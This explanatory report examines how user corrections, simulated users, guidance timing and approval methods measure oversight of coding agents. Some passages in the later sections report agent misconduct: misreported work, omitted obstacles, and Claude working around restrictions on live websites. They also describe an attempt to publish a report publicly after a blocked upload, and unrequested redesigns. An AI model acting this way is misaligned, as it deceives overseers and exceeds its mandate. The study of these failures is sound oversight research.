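Real users differ in what they know as well as in how demanding they are. In a study of Claude Code users, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's knowledge of the task on a five-point scale. Each prompt from a novice led to about five agent actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. At those rates, a job that takes 60 actions would need 12 prompts from the novice and five from the expert, even if the agent made the same mistakes for both.

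Much of that difference may reflect the kinds of tasks experts choose. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41%, much less than the raw gap.

Experts also got more from their interventions when something went wrong. In sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as failed tests or a frustrated user, 4% of novices and 15% of experts succeeded in a way that Anthropic could verify from the record. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A novice's low correction count could therefore mean that she gave up.

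These figures can't show whether experts correct agents more often, because Claude based its expertise ratings partly on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. A user who made many justified corrections was therefore more likely to get a high rating.

A small pilot shows how errors can go uncorrected when the user is less demanding. In *SWE-DIVE*, Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) had one agent work on the same bug in an astronomy library for different simulated users. A nitpicking user noticed that the agent had put code in the wrong file, asked for several small changes, and got a working fix after four turns. A vague user asked the agent to make sure that every case worked. The agent rewrote much of the file and broke ten tests that had previously passed, and the user replied that it looked fine. That run took three turns, so the agent would look slightly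 more autonomous in the run that went wrong. Across the pilot's 11 tasks, success rates were nearly the same for each type of user, and the sample is too small to show which type does best.

The user can also affect which agent ranks highest. Kim and colleagues replayed 58 sessions with five models and scored each on the goals it met and the number of user messages it needed. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on tasks where the user's requests didn't depend on what happened during the session, but fourth on tasks where they did. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first when the opening request was brief and third when it was detailed. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of these changes in rank may be noise. Still, a ranking based on users who don't write detailed specifications may not hold for a developer who does.

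### Does the simulator behave like a real user?

Wu and colleagues checked their simulator in two ways. First, they showed four annotators pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with the simulator, and asked them to pick the one with the real user. The annotators chose the simulator in 46% of 312 judgments (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). The interval includes 50%, so the annotators couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

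The test shows that the conversations look natural. The correction count depends more on whether a real user would have objected at the same moments, and annotators can't know that if the real user never worked with the agent.

For the second check, Wu and colleagues tested whether the simulator treated all seven agents alike. They compared its messages with the original user's requests and scored how well it had conveyed those requests to each agent without adding others. The scores were between 0.68 and 0.72, which makes it less likely that some agents received more corrections because the simulator gave them a different task.

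An independent test by Kim and colleagues, who built a competing simulator, was less favourable. They told one agent to repeat actions that real users had objected to and another to avoid them, then replayed 89 sessions with each. The second agent gives the user less to complain about, so a good simulator should make it look better. With *SWE-Together*'s simulator, the second agent won 55.6% of the comparisons, which is not significantly better than chance. With Kim and colleagues' own simulator, it won 66.3%.

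The main reason was that *SWE-Together*'s simulator had no prepared response to mistakes the original agent hadn't made. In 96.1% of replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. Agents that make new kinds of mistake may therefore receive too few corrections. Kim and colleagues ran the simulator on a different language model and scored the agents on success and total messages, so their result doesn't directly refute the −0.92, but it suggests the simulator is better at catching familiar errors than new ones.

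The simulator can also add turns that the agent didn't cause. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes a replay of a *SWE-Together* task in which GPT-6.1 Sol had made its changes and passed all seven of its tests. The simulator's view of the changes was empty, so it kept asking for evidence that the work existed. The agent spent three more turns providing it.

Broader studies suggest that simulated users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that the simulators inflated agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Basing a simulator on a recorded session, as Wu and colleagues do, may reduce this problem because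 the simulator's instructions include the original user's complaints.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can't interrupt an agent during a turn, edit files, or see what a program looks like on the screen. Being unable to interrupt probably matters least, since real users interrupt in only about 5% of turns. Not seeing the screen matters more for visual interfaces, which draw some of the most pushback in real sessions.

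Users also edit the code themselves. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found such edits in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. The researchers then inserted small, faulty edits into the code while nine models were fixing bugs, with a message attributing each edit to the user. Solve rates fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, but by only 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 and by 16.5 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B. MiniMax M2.7 dropped from third place to eighth. Ordinary edits should do less damage, since these were deliberately wrong. But an agent that handles user edits badly may need corrections in real use that *SWE-Together* would never record.

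### Failed runs and the weight of a nudge

User Correction counts failed runs as well as successful ones, which is part of why agents with higher pass rates have lower scores. Suppose every agent received one correction in each successful run and 2.5 in each failed run. Opus 4.8 would average about 1.56 and MiniMax-2.7 about 1.90, only because MiniMax-2.7 fails more often. This difference is a little under half of the gap in the published scores. To explain the whole gap this way, failed runs would have to receive about 3.5 corrections and successful ones only 0.1, so failures probably account for some of the gap but not all of it.

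Wu and colleagues set out to test whether a stronger model needs less intervention "to reach the same level of performance", but their table compares models at different levels of performance. The relationship held when they repeated the analysis on harder tasks and on tasks where the simulator made at least one correction. Neither subset separates successful runs from failed ones, so the hypothesis is still open. Reporting the average number of corrections separately for successful and failed runs would test it more directly.

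The weight of 0.2 for a nudge is also a judgment call. Wu and colleagues chose a low weight because a nudge puts less pressure on the agent than an explicit correction, but that doesn't explain why the weight should be 0.2 rather than 0.1 or 0.5. Suppose one agent draws 1.5 corrections and 0.45 nudges per task, and another draws 1.4 corrections and 0.65 nudges. Their scores are 1.59 and 1.53, about as far apart as the four middle models. With a weight of 0.5 they would tie, and with any higher weight the second agent would score worse. The gap between Opus 4.8 and MiniMax-2.7 is more than ten times the 0.06 gap in this example, so a different weight is much less likely to reverse their order.

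Neither score measures whether the corrections helped. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, gave agents feedback from a simulated user after a failed first attempt. With this feedback, MiniMax M2.7 fixed 38 of the 66 tasks it retried. But for GLM-5, a stronger model that could already learn from the test errors, adding a simulated user lowered the share of tasks solved within two attempts from 44.5% to 37.7%. Corrections can therefore make a strong agent do worse, yet User Correction counts them as help the agent needed.

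## Is guidance worth more at the start of a task or along the way?

A plain count of corrections doesn't show when each one arrives. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to build an invoice export, and the developer forgets to say that her accounting program reads only CSV files. The count goes up by one whether she mentions this after step 2 or after step 14, but by step 14 the agent has written a PDF generator, tested it and connected it to the export button, and it has to throw away most of its work.

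It is usually better to give the agent facts the user already knows at the start. But some useful guidance depends on what the agent finds out while it works, and developers often don't know what they want until they see a first version.

### How a missing fact loses value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, model this loss. The value of a missing fact is how much it raises the agent's chance of success. Commitment is the share of the work that already depends on the agent's guess about that fact. The model sets an upper limit:

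value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − commitment at time t)

Suppose the agent would succeed 80% of the time with complete instructions, but only 40% of the time without the file format. Telling it the format at the start is then worth 40 percentage points. Suppose telling it where the tax rates are is worth the same. After ten of the 20 steps, eight steps depend on the format and three on the tax rates, so commitment is 40% for the format and 15% for the tax rates. At that point, telling the agent the format is worth at most 24 points, and telling it where the tax rates are is worth at most 34.

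The example measures commitment as a share of the whole run. Gulati and colleagues define it as a share of the actions taken so far, but read literally, that definition would make the agent fully committed after a single action that depended on the format.

A late message can be worth less than the limit if the agent handles the change badly. In one of the paper's examples, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. They sometimes introduced rounding errors when they rescaled the numbers they had already produced.

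Gulati and colleagues expected facts about the goal to lose their value fastest, because nearly every later step depends on them. They expected facts about inputs, such as which database to use, to lose value more slowly. Only some steps use the data, and an agent can often find the right source by looking around.

### What happened when the fact arrived late

To test these predictions, they used 84 variants of benchmark tasks, each with some information removed from the instructions. Agents attempted every variant with complete instructions, with the information missing throughout, and with the information arriving 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. The percentages are based on how many actions the agent takes with complete instructions. The information came as a casual message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask for it. The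 experiment included over 6,000 runs with four models.

The table gives results for two of the three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that require several online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Benchmark | Complete from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
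|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Goal | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input | MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Input | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | MCP-Atlas | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
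| Constraint | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The goal results on MCP-Atlas fit the model well. Information about the goal added 38 points when given at 10% of the run, 10 points at 30%, and nothing by 70%. One task asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheets, and without further details, all three models chose JSON. When told early that the user wanted CSV, they produced it from the start. When told at 50%, two of the three had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

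These tasks take only six to 20 actions, so "10%" means after the first or second action. The sample is also small, with only 18 pairs of task and model, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.50 is from 14 successes to nine.

The results are less convincing for input information, which Gulati and colleagues conclude keeps its value until about halfway through a run. On MCP-Atlas, it added 13 points at 10% of the run but only three at both 30% and 50%, where goal information still added more. Input information held up better on SWE-Bench Pro, where it added 16 points even at 50%.

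On MCP-Atlas, agents did no better when they had the constraint from the start, so the benchmark can't show whether the timing of a constraint matters. On SWE-Bench Pro, the benefit of a constraint shrank slowly, from 25 points when it was given 10% of the way through the task to 12 points at 90%.

The data do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no clarification at all. On SWE-Bench Pro, every kind of information in the table still helped at the 90% point. Background context also helped then, though it was tested on only 12 task-model pairs. The clearest case of harm is input information at the 90% point on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 0.25, compared with 0.33 without it. With 28 pairs, that is a difference of about two successes.

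The SWE-Bench Pro results, the most relevant for software work, suggest that a late correction is often still worth making. Goal information given 70% of the way through the run recovered 35 of the 37 available points. One likely reason is that a coding agent can go back and edit a file, whereas in the commitment model, committed work can't be undone. Some of these tasks also take more than 100 actions, which leaves time for repairs even at 90%. But the score was lower at 50% than at 70%, which shows how noisy the figures are.

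Even when a late correction rescues the task, the agent has already done unnecessary work. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents took an average of 0.7 actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken when the correction came 10% of the way through the task, and 10.4 when it came 90% of the way through. These figures are upper bounds on the wasted work, since some of those actions may have given the agent useful information.

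It is also unclear how far the timing effects apply across models. Gulati and colleagues argue that the effects depend mainly on the task, because results were strongly correlated across models. The highest correlations (0.78 to 0.87) come from the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. Timing made almost no difference there, partly because agents solved at most 29% of the tasks even with complete instructions. The correlations probably show only that the models found the same tasks hard.

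### When agents ask for the fact themselves

In another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the agents could ask a simulated user for the missing information. They were warned that something important might be missing and instructed to ask about it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run |
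| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | Never asked |

On MCP-Atlas, a question about the goal would have helped most during the first few actions, but the two models that asked did so much later on average. Gemini 3 Flash would look the most autonomous of the three models by a count of interventions, but only because it guessed every time instead of asking. Newer models may ask earlier.

GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in fewer sessions (3% versus 11%). The models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to their questions, but the comparison shows that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it copes with incomplete instructions.

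### Guidance that depends on the agent's findings

The experiments so far concern facts the user knew all along. Users can also give advice about how to solve the problem, such as where a bug comes from and which function to change. The adviser may not know this until someone has looked at the code.

*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent advice once, just before it first edits the project's source code. When the agent tries to make that edit, the software blocks the edit and sends a record of the work so far to a second, stronger model. The stronger model writes a repair plan, and the agent continues with the plan added to its conversation. No people took part, so the experiments test technical advice rather than guidance about what a user wants.

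In 500 recorded runs on bug fixes, the median first edit came 60% of the way through. That is late by Gulati and colleagues' measure, the percentage of the run completed, but up to that point the agent has mostly read files, reproduced the bug and run tests, so it has little to undo. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of commitment, at least for coding agents that investigate first.

Patel and colleagues compared their method with two others that can intervene repeatedly. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) introduces the first, LivePlan, which monitors the agent using fixed rules and calls an adviser when, for example, the agent edits code before locating the problem, repeats the same actions, or tries to submit without testing. The second, the overseer from a system called SICA, reviews the run at intervals and decides whether to comment. All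 three used GPT-5.6 Sol to advise the same small coding model.

| Method | When advice can arrive | Python tasks solved | Tasks solved in nine languages | Cost of advice, Python tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Never | 50.2% | 28.3% | $0 |
| LivePlan | When a rule detects trouble | 61.8% | 39.3% | $26 |
| PAUSE | Once, before the first source edit | 65.0% | 43.0% | $26 |
| SICA overseer | At intervals | 67.6% | 44.3% | $232 |

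One well-timed plan gave most of the benefit of repeated reviews, at about a ninth of the cost on the Python tasks. SICA's adviser reviewed each of those runs about 20 times on average, while PAUSE's wrote at most one plan. The differences between PAUSE and the other two methods are small enough to be due to chance, so the table doesn't show which is best. The gain over no advice is much larger.

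Patel and colleagues tested timing by restoring failed runs to different points and giving the agent a new plan based on what it had found by then. Among the 161 tasks they could test at every point, a plan given at the agent's last recorded reasoning step before the first source edit rescued 56, a plan after 20% of the actions rescued 43, and a plan after 90% rescued 50. None of the differences is statistically significant, but the early plan did worst, which is the opposite of what happened with missing goals on MCP-Atlas. The adviser had seen less of the investigation after 20% of the actions, so it had less to base a plan on.

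The 90% result probably makes late advice look more useful than it is. Each restored run got the same number of fresh steps, so the agent had as many steps to carry out a late plan as an early one.

Another comparison kept the plan the same and changed only where the agent started. On 223 failed tasks, agents that resumed from before the first edit solved 79, while agents that started over solved 81. Getting the plan at the beginning therefore made almost no difference to how many tasks were solved. Starting over took about twice as many model calls, though, because the agent had to repeat its investigation.

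The quality of the advice mattered more than its timing. Agents that resumed without a plan solved 4.0% of those 223 tasks. They solved 5.4% with plans from their own model and 35.4% with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger gain came from a strong model helping a much weaker one. A developer who knows the code better than her agent might have a similar effect, but one who knows less could do harm. When Patel and colleagues resumed 178 runs that had originally succeeded, 26 failed with plans from a weaker adviser, compared with ten without a plan.

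### How often to check on a run

Even a good plan can become outdated when a test fails or the agent discovers something unexpected. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied how often an adviser should look at the work, using GPT-5.2 to advise a coding agent every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps on 300 bug-fixing tasks.

The best interval depended on whether the agent could solve the task alone. Of the 155 tasks that the agent had failed alone, it solved 24% with advice every three steps but only 14% with advice every 15 steps. Of the 145 tasks it had solved alone, it solved at least 88% at every interval. More frequent advice used about 50% more tokens on those tasks, where there was little room to improve the results.

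A supervisor doesn't know in advance which runs will fail, so Wang and colleagues adjust the interval between checks during the run. If the adviser finds at most minor problems, it waits longer before the next check. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the adviser discards the proposed step, asks for a new one, and goes back to frequent checks. With this method, one agent design solved 76 more tasks out of 300, and another solved 47 more.

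Advice can also derail a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) separates the runs an intervention rescues from those it disrupts. For one model, a warning worked better without its explanatory text. For another, replacing a generic warning with one written for the situation made results substantially worse.

Whether stepping in helps depends on how often the agent succeeds alone. Suppose advice rescues 20% of runs that would have failed and derails 10% of those that would have succeeded. An agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks alone would gain 12 successes and lose four. An agent that solves 70 would gain six and lose seven. Stepping in could therefore help a weak agent but hurt a strong one, unless the supervisor can tell which runs need help.

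Sometimes it is better to wait until the agent has finished. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared two methods on search tasks. In one, the agent reconsidered when it became uncertain during a run. The other checked the agent's confidence at the end and restarted the run if confidence was low. Checking at the end gave more accurate answers for both models on all three benchmarks, with a similar number of steps. The agents were already changing direction on their own when a search went badly. A failed search leaves little to clean up, so this result may not apply to an agent that changes a database.

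Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. The users said that when an agent made an error, continuing could spread it, but restarting would lose progress they had already checked. They wanted to go back to the step where the agent went wrong and redirect it from there, so the researchers built a tool that does this. Such tools reduce the work lost to late corrections because the user can undo part of the agent's work and keep the rest.

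### What users find out only by seeing the work

The strongest argument for guidance along the way is that users can't put everything in the first message. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding assistants built into code editors. Only 6% of messages asked for something new, while 25% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code, and 7% redirected an assistant whose code ran but didn't do what the developer wanted.

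Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones and more often set out the task, its background and rules for the assistant. Developers therefore give some guidance at the start, then react to what they see, which the researchers call progressive specification. Most of the projects had a single contributor, and the study didn't measure whether the sessions achieved their goals, so it can't show that this is the best way to work.

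Other recorded sessions show that the first message may omit many of a task's requirements. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed complete task descriptions from developers' conversations with agents. In 87.6% of tasks, the description relied on something the user had said after the opening message. In a smaller test on tasks completed in one session, descriptions based on the opening message alone covered 49% of the requirements, while those based on the whole conversation covered 78%. For tasks that took several sessions, the figures were 26% and 75%.

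A user who states a requirement late may have known it earlier but forgotten it or thought it too obvious to mention. To help separate such requirements from those the user couldn't have known earlier, Kim and colleagues looked for what prompted each request. Of 491 things that users wanted in recorded sessions, 291 had an identifiable condition that led the user to bring them up. This doesn't show whether users could have predicted those conditions.

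Feng and colleagues examined more directly whether an agent could have anticipated the 147 later requirements in their FeatureLoop benchmark. Annotators judged each requirement after reading only what the user had said up to that point. In 85 cases, the request took a new direction or depended on information that was not yet available. In 42 cases, earlier messages suggested the requirement, but only 16 of those requirements were specific enough and safe enough for the agent to build without asking. The researchers designed the requirements themselves, though they based the tasks on real requests from public projects.

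In FeatureLoop, agents completed an average of 40.3% of tasks across 12 models when they received all the requirements at the start, and 51.6% when they received the same requirements in stages. The average rose to 64.1% when the simulated user could also report failures. Every model did better with staged requirements than with the full specification.

This doesn't show that users should hold information back, because the agent had only one turn with the full specification, while each new request gave it another turn and another chance to notice problems. A fairer test would give the agent all the requirements at the start and the same number of turns. Staged work also has drawbacks, since 11.4% of requirements that had been working failed at a later check.

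On the benchmark by Raghavendra and colleagues, by contrast, the strongest agents did much worse when the user revealed the requirements gradually. The results may differ because of how the requirements arrived. FeatureLoop's stages build on each other in a sensible order, so a new request usually extends the existing code. The other benchmark's user often reveals names and fields only after the agent has chosen its own. Adding a date filter to a working export is easy, but renaming every field that the filter relies on means redoing finished work.

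### What to say first and what to leave for later

The best time for guidance therefore depends on when someone can know it and how much work the agent would have to redo if it came later. For the invoice export, that might look like this:

| Guidance | When to give it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The accounting program reads only CSV files | In the opening request | The developer knows it, and most of the work depends on it |
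| Amounts must never pass through rounded figures | In the opening request | Fixing finished code could introduce new errors |
| The tax rates are in a particular folder | In the opening request if she remembers it | The agent may find the folder itself, so a delay costs less |
| Reuse the export code from the customer page | After the agent has read the code, before it edits anything | The right approach depends on what the code contains |
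| Move the button and add a date filter | After a first working version | She may not know what she wants until she tries it |
| The accountant has switched to another program | As soon as she learns of it | Nobody could have included it in the request |

A user who is unsure about the goal can ask for a rough version first, so that she learns early some of what she would otherwise learn later. If the agent shows her a plain page with a button and three sample rows, she can ask for a date filter before it has written the rest. Similarly, reviewing a plan before the first edit lets her correct the technical approach early. One early decision can also replace several later interventions, as when a user approves a whole to-do list instead of ten separate actions.

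Late corrections in a log can therefore have quite different causes. If the developer says at step 14 that the file must be CSV, she could have said so at step 1, or the agent could have asked. If she asks at step 14 for a date filter that she thought of while trying the export, even a more detailed opening request would probably not have included it.

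## Which mistakes does each way of supervising catch?

A developer can correct only the mistakes she notices, and what she can notice depends on when she looks. If she reads the agent's plan for the invoice export, she may see that it would list customers instead of invoices, but she can't see a rounding error in code the agent hasn't written yet. If she looks only at the finished page, she may find the rounding error but never learn that the agent deleted a backup along the way. People also miss mistakes in work they review. A low correction count can therefore mean that the agent made few mistakes or that its supervisor noticed few of them.

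### Errors, noticing and corrections

If every error that somebody notices draws one correction, the count follows a simple identity:

corrections = errors × share noticed

An agent can receive fewer corrections than another and still leave more errors in the work. Suppose one agent makes 10 errors and its user notices and corrects 5 of them, leaving 5. Another agent makes 20 errors, but its user notices and corrects only 2, leaving 18.

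A falling count is just as ambiguous. If a user's corrections drop from 5 per task to 2 over a few months, the agent may be making fewer errors, or the user may be noticing fewer of them.

A session log shows only the errors that the user corrected. Estimating the total number of errors requires measuring the share that users notice, for instance by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. The estimate is very uncertain when that share is small. For example, 2 corrections imply 40 errors if users notice 5% of them, 20 if they notice 10%, and about 13 if they notice 15%.

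Real counts also include corrections that no error prompted, and a mistaken objection can make the work worse.

### What a supervisor can see at each moment

A supervisor can review a plan before the agent changes anything, approve each action before it runs, watch the run and interrupt it, or review the result. Most people combine these methods, but they see different things with each one.

Two experiments test parts of the comparison. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared people who could edit an agent's plan with people who could check its individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people refuse a dangerous command. A dagger (†) in the table marks a cell based on reasoning about what the supervisor can see, not on an experiment.

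| Mistake | Reviewing the plan | Approving each action | Watching and interrupting | Reviewing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal (exports customers) | Visible if the plan names the data† | Hard to see in a single command† | Visible once the agent opens the wrong data† | Visible, but the agent has done all the work† |
| Broken constraint (edits a page she told it to leave alone) | Not visible if the agent breaks it later (He and colleagues) | Visible, but most runs still ended wrong (He and colleagues) | Visible if she is looking at that moment† | Visible if it affects something she checks† |
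| Unsafe action (deletes a backup) | Visible only if the plan lists it† | Visible, but most testers approved it (Anthropic) | Visible, perhaps too late to stop it† | Visible only if it left a trace† |
| False progress report ("all tests pass") | The agent hasn't made it yet† | Not part of the request† | Visible if she compares the report with the log† | Visible if she runs the tests herself† |
| Hidden defect (rounds totals down) | The agent hasn't written it yet† | Visible only if the prompt shows the code† | Easy to miss as the code scrolls past† | Visible to good tests or close reading† |

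### Checking the plan or checking each action

Gaole He and colleagues recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, excluding the rest mainly for failing attention checks. Everyone got the same six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some neither. They earned a small bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

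The table shows how often three of the tasks, and all six on average, ended in a correct result:

| Task | Neither | Plan only | Each action only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan, faulty action) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Alarm (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

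In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and also sell dollars, but the plan put both transactions in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. Participants who checked each action could replace it with another, but they couldn't add a missing step, so none of them got a correct result. Only participants who could edit the plan could have succeeded, and about nine in ten of them failed too.

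The plan for the trip to Japan was good, but while carrying it out, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this. Checking each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, though most people still let the wrong itinerary through or failed to fix it.

In the alarm task, the agent's plan needed no changes, and participants who could edit it often made it worse. The success rate fell from 95% to 75% for those who could edit only the plan.

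Few people recognised a bad plan. Three of the six plans had flaws, and between 79% and 97% of the participants who received each flawed plan without being able to edit it said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but mostly not in the part of the currency plan that needed correcting.

Even among the 717 runs with a top-rated plan, about a third ended with a wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

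The exact percentages are a poor guide to current agents, because He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was far weaker than today's models, and none of the tasks involved software development. The average differences between the four groups were also not statistically significant. The link between the type of error and the moment of the check should still apply. A better model would make fewer of these errors, but a person who sees only the plan still can't see a mistake the agent makes afterwards.

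### How carefully people approve actions

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the commands they approve are probably safe, so the 97% alone doesn't show that users are careless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99%. Users may also reject a plan that contains no error because they prefer another design.

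The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If an agent proposed 100 such commands in each period, testers would refuse about 17 early on and about 5 later. The number of refusals in the log would fall by about 70% even though the agent was just as dangerous.

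Fatigue is a plausible reason for the decline, but people who click quickly may also get through more prompts. If so, the later group would include more testers who were careless from the start.

Anthropic published these results to promote an alternative called auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. The announcement doesn't give the false alarm rate in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a bad command couldn't harm them, so they may have looked less carefully than a developer protecting her company's database would.

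Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so their tasks may have differed between the modes.

Other research supports the idea that approval becomes a habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and experienced users are more likely than newcomers to approve everything automatically.

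Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval prompts in different products. Plans and previews of file changes contain the most information, but most prompts show only a raw command on one line. This may help explain why users reject plans much more often than commands.

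A user reviewing a short command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. Some reports fell into both groups.

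An agent can also do things the user didn't ask for without exceeding its permissions. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the workspace they had been given but did more than requested. An agent with permission to edit every file in a project can redesign the invoices page unasked without triggering a permission prompt.

A refusal doesn't necessarily end the attempt, because agents often look for another route. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do next. A person who had just approved the upload would have needed to notice that the new command, which had the same purpose, sent the report somewhere public.

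### Watching the run and reading the agent's report

Someone who watches a run sees each command in the context of the ones before it, which should make a mistake easier to recognise. But they have to follow a long, often confusing log.

Yan and colleagues tested how well people understand such logs. They wrote a multiple-choice question about each of ten extracts from real coding sessions, asking what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong or why. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered five questions from ordinary text logs and five from diagrams of the same kind of run. They got 76% right with the text logs, taking about 100 seconds per question, and 95% right with the diagrams, taking 44 seconds.

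These figures probably overstate what people notice in practice. The questions told participants what to look for, but a developer watching a live run first has to realise that something is wrong. And most of the 12 users Yan and colleagues interviewed looked at the run after it had finished instead of watching continuously. Others followed the steps live if a task was ambiguous or risky.

Visible failures can also distract from the ones that matter. One user asked an agent to compare two ways of building an interface and present the results as a web page. The diagram marked three failures in red. A count of failures would have treated them alike, but only two mattered. In one, a search tool briefly refused requests, which was harmless because later searches worked. The other two happened because the agent lacked the tool for writing files, so it never produced the page.

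Many users read only the agent's final report, so a misleading report can hide an error from them. Tang and colleagues found in session logs that agents misreported their own work in more than a fifth of the breakdowns developers had noticed. Yan and colleagues' interviewees also doubted agents' summaries, in which agents often claim to have done something without giving evidence.

An omission from an agent's report is even harder to catch than a false claim, because the user has no statement to check. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. For example, a model might not say that a missing file had blocked part of its work. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, and extra instructions in the company's coding agent made the omissions much less common.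 Without such instructions, a developer who uses the agent's report to decide what to check could make fewer corrections with the newer model, even if its work contained as many gaps.

Errors can go unnoticed for a long time, even at a company that studies its agents closely. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, the company took about two months to detect and report what the model had done. Until then, that run would have counted as needing no corrections.

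### Reviewing the finished work

When the developer reviews the result, she can run the code and read the changes as a whole. But some defects, such as security vulnerabilities, don't show when she tries the program. An invoice page can work perfectly and still let a stranger download the files.

Baumann and colleagues looked for such defects in the SWE-chat collection. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit, and counted the new findings in the files that had changed. They then grouped the results by who had written the committed code:

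| Who wrote the committed code | Prompts with pushback | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | Agent's lines that reached the commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote at least 99% | About 46% | 0.47 | 65.0% |
| Agent and human both wrote some | About 46% | 0.15 | 55.9% |
| Human wrote all of it | About 46% | 0.12 | Not applicable |

When the agent wrote nearly all the code, commits introduced about one new vulnerability per 2,100 lines, compared with one per 6,700 lines in collaborative work. Users pushed back equally often in both cases, so pushback alone would not have shown this difference.

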